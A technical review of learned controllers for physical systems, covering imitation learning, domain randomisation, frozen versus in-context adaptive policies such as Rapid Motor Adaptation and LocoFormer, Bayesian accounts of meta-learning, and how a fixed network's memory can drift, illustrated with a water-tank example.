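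The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which pair it has. Each expert would destabilise the other's plant. Doing nothing would be safe on both plants but would imitate neither expert, so a smooth policy that imitates well must destabilise one of the plants. In a simulation of such a plant, sending random commands or none gave larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and both approaches ended up doing better than every learned policy in the comparison.

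This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also show ways to avoid it. Plain imitation works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of nearby states. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time had smaller errors.

Another remedy, called DAgger, is to run the learned controller, record the states it reaches and have the expert label them with the correct actions. This lets an unproven controller operate the plant. For vehicle steering, *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) therefore collects such data only with policies that already have a stability certificate.

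Even a safety improvement can cause distribution shift if other people or vehicles react to the controller. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), engineers measure how far other road users depart from their predicted paths and widen the controller's safety distances accordingly. Those road users then behave differently around the more cautious controller, so the measurements are no longer accurate.

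Small errors can add up to a large one in the plant's state even though the policy's weights don't change. This compounding error can resemble drift, but returning the plant to a familiar state ends the episode. The same policy can still fail again in the same way.

### Lippi's three errors

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, sorts the errors of a neural network in a control loop by the stage at which they arise:

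- *Identification error* arises while engineers collect data. An unstable plant needs a working controller during the recording, and that controller responds to disturbances. Its commands are then correlated with the disturbances, so training can build the effects of noise into the network as if they were properties of the plant.
- *Action error* arises at deployment, when the network's commands change which states the plant visits.
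- *Tracking error* arises if the network goes on learning. The best weights depend on the states the plant visits, and as these change the actual weights lag behind.

A frozen network can have only identification error and action error. Lippi derives the size of the shift behind the action error from a sensitivity calculation. Write the plant as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) and the controller as u(t) = g(x(t), θ), where θ stands for the weights. Let S(t) be the derivative of the state with respect to the weights, which measures how far a small change in the weights has moved the plant by time t. The chain rule gives

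S(t+1) = ΦS(t) + Λ,

where Φ = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂x) and Λ = (∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂θ).

Φ describes how the closed loop carries a deviation from one step to the next, and Λ is the deviation that the changed weights add at each step. If the loop is stable and both matrices are roughly constant, S settles at the value that satisfies S = ΦS + Λ, which is (I − Φ)⁻¹Λ. A frozen network whose weights differ from the best ones by Δθ therefore displaces the plant by about

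Δx = (I − Φ)⁻¹ΛΔθ.

The displacement is zero only if the wrong weights happen to leave the commands unchanged. It is larger when the loop is close to instability. In one dimension, the factor (I − Φ)⁻¹ is 2 when Φ is 0.5 and 20 when Φ is 0.95. For the tank, the same calculation in continuous time gives a displacement of −d/k² per unit of gain, so a gain of 9 instead of 10 raises the level by about 0.01. If the plant was at a point of minimum cost, the displacement increases the cost by about ½ΔxᵀHΔx, where H is the curvature of the cost.

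This is a fixed offset, and nothing in the formula grows with time. Any divergence has to come from nonlinear behaviour that the formula leaves out.

### The oscillator experiment

Lippi tested the idea on a simulated joint of a wearable robot, described as a Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The plant is

x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + 0.15x(t)³ + u(t) + noise,

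where x is the joint's angle in radians, with stops at −5 and 5. Without control it is unstable, because 1.05 is greater than one.

The experiment had three phases. A conventional fixed controller first made the joint follow a small sine wave of amplitude 0.3 for 150 steps. Lippi then trained a network with eight hidden neurons on the error this controller left, froze the network, and ran both together on a much larger wave. In the last phase, the network updated its weights at every step with *gradient clipping*, which caps the size of the gradient used in each update.

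With the frozen network, the joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The table gives mean squared differences between the joint's angle and its reference. The first five rows are averages over the 36 runs in which the frozen network stayed stable, and the last two come from a separate comparison.

| Controller | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| with frozen network | 0.122 |
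| with online learning and clipping | 0.0044 |
| with online learning at a low rate | 0.710 |
| with online learning at a high rate, without clipping | 19.3 |
| model-reference adaptive control | 0.0062 |
| with frozen network, identification bias removed | 0.212 |

An error of 19.3 corresponds to a typical deviation of 4.4 radians, so the joint was swinging through almost its full range. Fast adaptation without clipping was therefore far worse than no adaptation. But the test raised the learning rate and removed the clipping together, so it cannot show which change caused the error.

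The frozen network's average of 0.122 leaves out the 64 runs in which it failed. In the remaining runs it did moderately better than the conventional controller alone. Whether it failed depended on the noise.

Lippi attributes the collapse to the network's own effect on the states the joint visits. The design does not isolate that effect, because the reference amplitude increased when the network was switched on. At an amplitude of 0.3 the cubic term is at most 0.004, well below the noise level of 0.025, so the training data contained almost no information about it. No model fitted to those data could have reliably estimated the stiffness of a large swing. This also explains why removing the identification bias did not help. Switching on the network while keeping the small wave would have tested the action error alone.

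The classical baseline had an amplitude error of 2.5%, close to that of the best network. Lippi attributes the remaining error to the method's linear structure, which cannot represent the cubic stiffness. But an engineer could add an x³ term with an adjustable coefficient to an adaptive law and keep the classical proof, so the limitation is specific to the version tested.

The conventional controller stayed active in every phase that used a network, and the analysis assumes that it keeps the loop stable for any fixed weights. The divergent runs show that it can fail to stabilise the loop. The network reads the joint's angle, so its output adds to the loop gain and can cancel the conventional controller's correction. The good online result is also evidence only about a learner that assists an existing stabilising controller, on one simulated joint near its operating range.

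### Training on many plants at once

Engineers usually prepare a frozen policy for unknown conditions through *domain randomisation*, which means training it in simulation while randomly varying many physical parameters. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the usual ones, including mass, friction, actuator strength, delay and sensor noise.

Randomisation during training can determine whether a robot works or falls over immediately. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained with and without randomisation survived about equally often in simulation. On the physical bicycle, those trained without it caused strong vibrations and immediate falls, which the simulation results had not predicted.

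*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) states the problem for linear plants with a quadratic cost. The designer looks for a single gain K that stabilises every plant in a distribution and minimises the average cost over them. The theory assumes such a gain exists, which is true if the plants are similar enough. If half the simulated pumps ran backwards, no fixed gain could stabilise them all.

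Even when a common gain exists, using it can make control less accurate. To keep the tank's gain no higher than half the limit for every lag up to 0.25 seconds, the engineer must lower it from 10 to 4, which raises the steady error from 0.1 to 0.25 on both new and worn pumps. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow randomisation ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones.

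*Robust control* is an older alternative that designs for the worst plant in a set instead of the average. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares it with domain randomisation for linear plants whose parameters the designer estimates from data. With plenty of data and well-chosen ranges, randomisation approaches the best possible controller as fast as any method can. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilise a plant that the designer knows only roughly.

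Randomisation also varies only what the simulator contains. If the tank's simulator had no pump lag, training would still favour a gain too high for the real pump, however widely engineers varied the inflow. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports a similar problem with four-legged robots. Policies trained with randomised dynamics alone did not transfer to the real machines, and engineers first had to improve the actuator model, then randomise what remained uncertain.

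### A heavy load and an oiled floor

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-legged robot outside its training range. The robot weighs about 19 kg and stands on point feet, which makes it sensitive to changes in mass and friction. Its original policy had trained with loads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.2. The policy failed all five trials with 15 kg mounted on the torso, and all five in a separate test on a plastic sheet coated with oil. It reads a short history of its own measurements, so it is not strictly frozen, but this memory did not prevent the failures.

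For each condition, the team then collected about 30 minutes of data on the real robot and used it to adjust a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. They fine-tuned the policy by reinforcement learning inside this learned model, without further trials on the robot. When frozen again, the new policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on the oil. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%, but the difference from the original policy is hard to attribute to chance.

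The team could have trained with wider ranges from the start. They tested this only in simulation, alongside two other methods. The table gives the share of walking commands the simulated robot completed without failure.

| Method | 15 kg load | Low friction |
|---|---|---|
| narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
| wide randomisation, covering both conditions | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, a policy with memory | 70% | 95% |
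| retraining in a simulator fitted to the new data | 96% | 0% |
| fine-tuning in the learned model | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomisation stayed up by walking on its knees. It scored zero because the team required upright walking, and a milder criterion would have given it a higher score. The policy trained in the fitted simulator failed on the slippery floor because the fitting procedure estimated the friction at 0.89 when it was 0.25.

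The learned model was also vulnerable to distribution shift. When Dai and colleagues trained it on recordings from a single policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that fell immediately in the full simulator. They avoided this by recording with 20 different policies, including nearly finished versions saved during training. In a simulated test with a fixed amount of data, policies fine-tuned in a model built from one policy's recordings earned a normalised return of 0.15, compared with 0.90 when the recordings came from 320 policies. This fits Simchowitz and colleagues' finding that widely spread data limit compounding error.

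### The case for freezing

Engineers can look for the causes of all these failures before release or monitor them from outside, and the policy they test does not change afterwards. Aviation regulators put great weight on the policy staying fixed. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2024, distinguishes "learned" systems, which are static in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. A manufacturer can retrain a learned system on data from service, but each new version has to pass safety assurance before release. Nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research topic.

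Standards bodies have made the same choice. The joint American and European standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, will at first cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, according to the aviation publication The Air Current. EUROCAE, the European body responsible, has listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A 2024 NASA report on certification evidence also concentrates on static networks trained offline with supervision. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, such as the tokamak controller, would at first fall outside ARP6983/ED-324 even though its weights never change.

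Fixed weights also make mathematical guarantees possible. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Verification software must determine whether the network's output stays within a band around a simpler, piecewise linear model. Such a proof covers every input in a region, including untested ones, and remains valid as long as the weights don't change. It doesn't cover how the aircraft responds to the network's output.

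*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) includes the plant in its analysis. US aviation rules use separate margins for gain and phase, but a loop with large margins of both kinds can still become unstable if gain and phase change slightly together. The paper therefore uses a *disk margin*, which allows for simultaneous changes. In its symmetric form, a disk margin of 2/3 guarantees stability for any gain between half and double the nominal value. After each training step, the method checks the margin and replaces any controller it cannot certify with a nearby one that it can. The guarantee holds for plants that are linear apart from uncertainties and nonlinearities with known bounds, so someone still has to establish those bounds for the real machine.

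Freezing also makes rollback simple, because reinstalling the previous version restores the previous policy exactly. This fixes problems caused by a bad release but not those caused by a worn pump, since the old version would have to work with the same pump. For this reason, the FAA requires developers to consider the full range of conditions over a product's lifetime and to use in-service monitoring to deal with later departures from that range.

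A frozen gain of 10 is a sound choice for the tank if staff regularly time how quickly the oscillation decays and replace the pump well before its lag reaches 0.2 seconds. Inspection cannot help a robot that picks up a heavy load while walking. Its designers must either accept a policy cautious enough for every load or let something in the controller change while it runs.

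## When does a policy that reads its own history count as adaptive?

A single frozen gain has to suit every pump the tank might have, so the engineer had to lower it from 10 to 4. A controller that could tell the pumps apart could use a gain of 10 for a new pump with a lag of 0.1 seconds and keep 4 for a worn pump with a lag of 0.25 seconds. An in-context adapter can do this using its record of recent commands and levels, because the level responds later to a command when the pump is slow.

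A good fixed response can succeed often, so a high success rate does not prove that a controller uses its history to adapt.

### Training with the plant's parameters hidden

For the tank, training would go as follows:

1. The simulator draws a pump at random from a chosen range and hides its lag from the network.
2. The network controls the level for an episode. At each step it reads the level, its previous command and its own memory, which starts in the same state every time.
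3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward, averaged over many episodes with many different pumps.
4. Engineers freeze the weights and connect the network to a real pump.

In step 3, a network that ignored its memory could do no better than the best single compromise. A network that uses its early readings to move its later commands towards a suitable gain gets more reward on average, so training pushes the weights towards this behaviour. The weights therefore come to hold an identification procedure that nobody programmed, while the memory holds its current result.

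This is domain randomisation with a memory added. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) used this combination and automatically widened the range of simulated conditions during training. The paper reported signs of *meta-learning*, in which training produces a procedure for learning as well as a skill.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) had set out to produce such a procedure. Their recurrent network receives the observation, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory persists across several episodes of the same task and resets when the simulator draws a new task. Training maximises the total reward over these episodes, so exploring in an early episode can be worthwhile if it raises the reward in later ones. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes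 this as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the memory.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on *bandit problems*, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of paying out. With 5 options and 10 choices, the network collected 6.7 rewards on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, which is optimal for a closely related version of the problem. With 50 options and 500 choices, the network collected 439, the Gittins index 464, and random choice 250. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not a lack of memory. In small mazes, the average path to a hidden target fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second, although the network sometimes lost track of the target and searched again.

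Duan and colleagues trace their formulation to *dual control*, A. A. Feldbaum's 1960 theory that a controller's actions affect both the plant and the controller's estimate of it. The tank's steady level is d/k whatever the pump's lag, so a steady level provides no evidence about the lag. A network trained on total reward could learn to disturb the level slightly when the information is worth the temporary error. Designers of classical adaptive controllers face the same conflict between persistent excitation and steady operation.

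### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In RL², training determines what the memory should hold. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) specified what it should hold in advance, for a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, and trained their controller in two stages.

In the first stage, a walking policy received *privileged information*, which is available in simulation but not on the real robot. It consisted of 17 numbers describing the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network compressed them into eight numbers, which the policy read along with the robot's state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trained the encoder and the policy together, so the eight numbers came to represent what mattered for choosing an action.

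In the second stage, a separate network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. This is possible because how a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one depends on the load, the motors and the ground. The team trained the estimator on walks in which the policy acted on the estimator's own imperfect estimates, so the data included the stumbles those estimates caused. DAgger uses the same idea to remedy compounding error in imitation learning. On the real robot, the estimator ran 10 times a second and the policy 100 times.

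When the robot walked onto an oiled plastic sheet, two of the eight numbers changed as its feet began to slip. Both numbers stayed changed after the robot recovered its stride, because the surface was still slippery. The robot crossed the oil in 90% of runs.

The table gives success rates in simulation, where conditions changed during each run and ranged slightly beyond those in training.

| Policy | Success |
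|---|---|
| trained with randomisation, no estimate of conditions | 62.4% |
| with an estimate of the 17 physical parameters | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation without its estimator | 52.1% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| expert that receives the true eight numbers | 76.2% |

The policy trained on randomisation alone, which has no estimate, succeeds 62.4% of the time. Rapid Motor Adaptation's success rate is 11.1 points higher, and the expert's is 13.8 points higher. Removing the estimator from Rapid Motor Adaptation lowers its success rate by 21.4 points, but this overstates the value of adaptation, because the remaining policy was trained with correct information and never learned to walk without it. The policy trained on randomisation alone is the fairer comparison.

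Estimating the physical parameters gave worse results than estimating nothing. Kumar and colleagues point out that different parameters can have identical effects on the robot's motion, so the data isn't enough to tell them apart. The eight numbers estimated instead only have to lead to the right action. Similarly, a classical adaptive controller can track its reference well even if its gain never reaches the true value.

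### LocoFormer

Half a second of history may be enough to detect a heavy load, but a network that controls an unknown body needs a longer history. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one network on about 100,000 randomly generated two- and four-legged robots, some with wheels. The network receives no description of the body it controls.

The policy keeps its memory across all attempts, even after a fall. In training, each simulated robot may fall and restart any number of times within a random time limit before a final attempt. The reward counts over the whole series, as in RL². The policy can therefore use a failed attempt to improve later ones.

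The network is a *transformer*, which computes each output by weighting stored entries from earlier time steps. Computing time rises steeply with the length of the record, so the designers divide the record into segments. When processing a segment, the network also reads the cached results of the previous one, but training sends no corrections back into the cached part. Those results depend on the segment before them, so each layer extends the memory by one segment. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, information can reach back at most 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

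In operation, the designers limit the cache to the longest history that the network read directly in training. With segments of 128 steps, that is 255 steps, or about five seconds. The limit is prudent because a memory can fail beyond the length seen in training.

Liu and colleagues tested the network in simulation on ten real robot designs that were not in its training set. The score is the average distance covered towards a random goal over 1,000 environments with rough ground, scaled from 0 to 1. The GRU is a recurrent network trained in the same way. The conditioned policy is a transformer that receives the robot's geometry but has a memory of only 64 steps. Each expert was trained on the robot it controls.

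| Robot | LocoFormer, at once | LocoFormer, after 5 s | GRU | Conditioned | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, biped | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| H1, biped | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GR1, biped | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| TRON1, biped | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Berkeley Humanoid, biped | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| A1, quadruped | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
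| Spot, quadruped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AnyMal C, quadruped | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| TRON1-W, wheeled | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Go2-W, wheeled | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The GRU's low scores show that memory alone is not enough. Five seconds of experience raised LocoFormer's average by only 0.02, and nearly half of that gain came from TRON1, a biped without ankle joints. In the simulation, TRON1 fell in its first attempts but walked well by the fourth. The weights did not change, so the improvement must have come from the memory.

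The initial score of 0.96 is harder to interpret because the memory is already active during the scored run, so the score reflects both a good default and any adaptation in the first few seconds. None of the comparison policies has the same architecture and training without the memory. The conditioned policy comes closest, but it has extra information about the body, and it does almost as well on several robots.

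### The memory as a Bayesian estimate

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive what an ideal network of this kind would compute. Let θ stand for the plant's hidden parameters, which the simulator draws from a distribution P(θ). Among all training runs with the same past, the next observation x follows the distribution

P(x | past) = Σ P(x | θ, past) P(θ | past),

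where the sum runs over all possible values of θ. The last factor is the *posterior*, the probability of each θ after Bayes' rule has combined the training distribution with the evidence so far. A network that trains to predict x gets the best average score (measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome) by producing exactly this distribution. It therefore behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule, although nobody has shown it θ or programmed the rule. The training distribution plays the part of the *prior*, the probabilities assumed before any evidence.

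The memory has to be a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it keeps everything in the past that affects the prediction. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, just two counts are enough. After h heads in t tosses, the best estimate of the chance of another head is (h + 1)/(t + 2). The argument extends to control, where a policy that earns the highest possible average reward in training is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that it balances exploration against immediate reward as well as possible given the prior.

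In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on ten prediction tasks and four bandit problems, each 20 steps long and simple enough to have a known optimal solution. The trained recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal solutions. The researchers could also translate between a network's memory and the optimal statistics, though less accurately in one direction, probably because the networks retained unnecessary details such as the order of the tosses.

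An untrained network's memory often matched the optimal statistics about as well as a trained one's, because a large random network tends to give every history its own internal state. So finding a plant's identity in a controller's memory is weak evidence that the controller uses it. This caution applies to LocoFormer's finding that its internal signals look alike for four humanoid robots in the first second and form separate clusters by the fifth. The clusters show that the signals contain information about the body, but only the robot's behaviour can show whether that information improves its walking.

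Nobody has made the same comparison for a walking robot, where the optimal solution is too hard to compute. Mikulik and colleagues caution that on complex tasks, training may not reach the optimum or the network may be unable to represent it.

In the tank, the prior affects how quickly a controller can identify its pump. Suppose half the training pumps are new and half are worn. After some command, the tank levels they produce differ by 0.01, which is also the standard deviation of the sensor noise. Each independent reading then moves the natural logarithm of the odds towards the correct pump by 0.5 on average, so ten readings typically give odds of about 150 to 1. If only one training pump in 1,000 were worn, ten readings from a worn pump would still leave the odds at about 7 to 1 in favour of a new one.

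### The comparison with indirect adaptive control

*Indirect adaptive control* makes the same two steps explicit. An estimator fits a model's parameters to the data, and a design rule turns the estimate into controller settings. Åström's bursting controller belongs to this class because it estimated p and used the estimate to choose its action. Rapid Motor Adaptation has the same structure, with the policy in place of the design rule. Kumar and colleagues compare their estimator to a Kalman filter and to online system identification.

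It also inherits a weakness, because the policy acts as if the estimate were exactly right, which control engineers call *certainty equivalence*. Training minimises the estimator's squared error, so the best output is the average of the possible values, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose an estimator for the tank output the gain directly, where 10 suits a new pump and 4 suits a worn one, and the record so far made a new pump three times as likely. It would output the weighted average, 8.5, but a worn pump is unstable above 8. If the pump were worn, the growing oscillation would provide the evidence needed to correct the estimate. A policy trained on total reward, as in RL² and LocoFormer, loses reward in such cases during training, so it can learn to start with the lower gain and raise it later.

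Both approaches assume that the real plant belongs to a known family. A classical estimator needs a model with the right structure. The argument of Ortega and colleagues holds only if the plant is one that could have been drawn in training, which is the counterpart of the matching assumption in model-reference control. If the plant is outside the family, a classical estimate keeps changing with the data and may reach a dangerous value. A network's response then depends on how its learned function extends to unfamiliar histories, and engineers have no explicit adaptive law to analyse.

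*LILAD* (2025) extends a classical stability guarantee to in-context learning. One transformer predicts a plant's motion from a short record, a second produces a Lyapunov function, and a correction to the predictions ensures that the function decreases. The guarantee covers the model's predictions, but the paper leaves adaptive control to future work and so offers no proof about a controller acting on a real plant.

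### Separating adaptation from a good default

An engineer can test for adaptation by keeping the weights fixed and changing how much history the network can read. The success rate with almost no history measures the default behaviour. If the success rate rises as the history gets longer, the difference is due to adaptation.

Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, ran this test on a simulated cartpole, a cart that must swing up a hinged pole and balance it. The cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length varied between systems. For each training system, the team computed an expert controller from the true values, and a transformer learned to imitate the experts without seeing those values. In each test, the transformer first received a record of the cartpole moving with no force applied. It then took control, and each new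 step replaced the oldest one in the record.

With a record of one step, the fully trained transformer still stabilised some systems. One step cannot determine three unknown parameters, so these successes came from a memorised default. The network learned this default late in training. An earlier version, with half the training, relied on the record, stabilising no systems at one step and improving with longer records.

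The comparison controller in the table is a conventional one designed for the average training system. Each row covers 100 systems.

| Test systems | Fixed average controller | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| within the training range | 78% | 86% with 50 steps |
| lighter and shorter than in training | 0% | higher than within the range, with long records |
| heavier and longer than in training | 20% | falls between 25 and 50 steps |

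Within the training range, a fixed controller, which never adapts, did nearly as well as the transformer, and the eight-point difference could be chance on 100 systems. The results on the lighter systems are much better evidence of adaptation, because the fixed controller failed on all of them and the transformer's success rate generally rose as its record grew to 25 steps.

The training data mattered more than the history the transformer read. Smith and colleagues had added random disturbances to the experts' demonstrations near the balance point, so that the data included recoveries from small errors. Without these disturbances, success within the training range fell from 86% to 5%. The transformer still read 50 steps of history, so it had the same evidence about the plant, but it had not learned the corrections that keep errors from compounding.

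On a harder system, a two-link arm with a motor only at its elbow, the average controller stabilised 26% of systems within the training range and the transformer 74%. A single average controller fits this range poorly, so a controller can gain more by adapting. Within the range, a recurrent network matched the transformer for every history longer than one step. Outside the range, with a 50-step history, the transformer stabilised 22% of systems and the recurrent network 14%.

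Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for robot hands in *DexFormer*, training one transformer policy to grasp with three different hands without specifying which hand it controlled. The policy succeeded in 73.0% of simulated attempts on average with a single observation and 77.5% with five. The longer history raised success from 56% to 74% on the standard Allegro hand but lowered it from 78% to 72% on the standard RAPID hand. Even a single observation includes joint and fingertip positions, which can reveal a lot about the hand. For the physical experiments, the team trained a simpler feedforward network to copy the policy, so those results are not evidence about the transformer's use of history.

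In the walking, cartpole and grasping tests, policies with little or no history achieved most of the success seen within or near the training range, so a policy can score high there while adapting very little. Engineers who want evidence of adaptation need to test on plants different enough that no single response suits them all.

### When history changes the action but not for the better

A policy can respond to its memory without using it correctly. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested a robot policy on a task where the robot lifts a block off one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray. They created pairs of histories that ended in an identical scene but required different trays, then compared the policy's actions when given each history.

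Swapping the history changed the action in all 64 pairs, but the policy chose the correct tray for both histories, under every random seed, in only 20 of them. It had completed the ordinary task in all 20 qualifying runs. In a second task, the swap again changed every action, but the policy chose the same tray for both histories.

This memory is of a past event, not the plant's dynamics, but the method would work for the tank. An engineer would connect a new pump but give the network a history recorded from a worn one. A network that relies on its history should respond with the gentle gain of 4, then correct itself as readings from the new pump replace the old record.

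Longer histories can also reduce performance. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) found that extending a robot policy's history made it worse at tasks that need no memory, and added a learned gate that turns the memory off when it is not useful. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), policies with a history fitted the expert's data more closely than policies without one but could perform worse in operation. The paper gives two possible reasons: the network may learn to repeat its previous action, which is usually close to the expert's next one, and a longer input has more ways to differ from the training data (distribution shift). Smith and colleagues suggest a related cause for the decline on heavy cartpoles, which is that additional context can contain misleading correlations.

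### Limits set by the training range

Under Bayes' rule, a plant with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the evidence. Suppose the tank gets a pump with a lag of 0.6 seconds, for which the highest stable gain is 3.3. An ideal Bayesian controller trained only on the new and worn pumps would identify it as the worn one, apply a gain of 4 and destabilise the loop. A real network might extrapolate to a lower gain, but its training doesn't ensure this.

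A policy that reads its own history would not necessarily become more cautious. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty exactly. The paper changes the training procedure so that agents behave differently when they lack knowledge, and shows the effect in simple decision problems.

*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) compares methods that can in theory eventually learn tasks outside their training range with methods that lack this guarantee. In most cases, the methods with the guarantee adapted reasonably well to such tasks and the others did not. A network that changes only its memory lacks the guarantee. Engineers can also let the weights change, as some have with Rapid Motor Adaptation, but this makes the controller a continual learner.

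LocoFormer shows how far a wide training range can extend these limits. While a four-legged robot was walking, the team locked one of its knees, in effect leaving it with three legs. Training had included no three-legged robots. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking again after two to three seconds. Another robot switched from rolling to walking when the team locked its wheels, and went back to rolling after they unlocked them. The team reported no success rates for these demonstrations and did not repeat them with the memory erased.

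A larger test in simulation supports them. Liu and colleagues doubled the ranges of the randomised parameters and ran 50,000 episodes for each setting. Robots stayed upright longer when the network had more time to adapt beforehand, and the improvement continued over several seconds.

These results do not contradict the Bayesian account, because the simulator not only used different robot designs but also varied joint limits, motor gains and inertia widely and disturbed the robots while they moved. The network's inputs from a locked knee may resemble those from a joint with almost no range of movement, a case that training could have included.

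Distance from the training range is also a poor guide to how well a network will adapt. The robot with Rapid Motor Adaptation carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate after training with at most 6 kg. In the cartpole experiment, training used poles of up to 2.0 kg. The heavy cartpoles started at almost exactly that mass, yet the longest history made the results on them worse.

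## Can the memory of a fixed network drift or go unstable?

An in-context adapter never changes its weights, but its memory persists from step to step and can alter its loop gain. Noise and disturbances keep entering the memory. Whether the memory drifts depends on whether it adds them up and whether anything limits or reverses the total. Both depend on the *write rule*, the way new evidence enters the memory.

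### Which memories can accumulate

| Memory | What a new observation does | Can the stored values grow without bound? |
|---|---|---|
| sliding window | displaces the oldest entry | no, if the inputs are bounded |
| saturating recurrent state | mixes a bounded value into the old state | no |
| growing cache | adds an entry and leaves the others alone | no, but the number of entries can |
| overwritten summary | helps to compute a replacement | no, if the replacement is bounded |
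| additive summary | adds to the existing total | yes |

The GRU, the recurrent network compared with LocoFormer, computes each number in its state as h(t) = (1 − z)h(t−1) + zc, where z lies between 0 and 1 and c between −1 and 1. This is a weighted average of the previous number and c, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range whatever the inputs.

A transformer with a growing cache reads its entries through attention weights that sum to one, so the result is a weighted average that stays within the range of the stored values however long the record becomes. *Linear attention*, a variant that needs less compute, replaces the cache with a running sum. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the size of this sum drifted as the record grew if each entry could use only earlier ones, as any real-time controller must. Rescaling the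 sum to a fixed size at each reading removes the growth, but the direction of the stored state can still change.

### The tank with its gain in memory

Suppose a fixed network controls the tank with the new pump, where the loop becomes unstable if the gain exceeds 20. The network's memory is one number, which it uses as the gain and updates every ten seconds. If each update adds the squared level accumulated since the last one, the memory follows the adaptive law from the first section almost exactly. With the same start and inflow, the loop again becomes unstable after about 2,670 seconds, although no weight has changed.

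The gain can drift even if the additions don't come from a squared error. If they average 0.05 for any reason, such as a slight bias in the network's output, a gain of 10 grows to 20 after 200 writes, or 33 minutes. Additions that average zero can also make the gain wander at random. If they are independent and typically 0.5 in size, the gain's typical distance from its starting value reaches 10 after 400 writes.

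The network can instead overwrite the number at each update. It computes a new value s from the old memory and the last ten seconds of data, then sets the gain to 7 + 3 tanh(s), which stays between 4 and 10 for any inflow and any length of run. This limit works like projection in adaptive control, except that it comes from the network's form and trained weights instead of a stability calculation. Gains at the top of the range would still destabilise a worn pump. The gain can also drift within the range, because a network can learn to add a little to the old value at each update.

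Bounding only the output is a poor substitute for bounding the memory. Suppose the network keeps a running total s and computes the gain from it with the same formula. After 1,000 additions of 0.05, the total is 50 and the gain is at 10. If the pump then wears out and each write becomes −0.05, the gain doesn't move noticeably for nearly 1,000 writes, or almost three hours. Control engineers call the same fault in an integral term *windup*.

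### The Recurrent Summary Memory study

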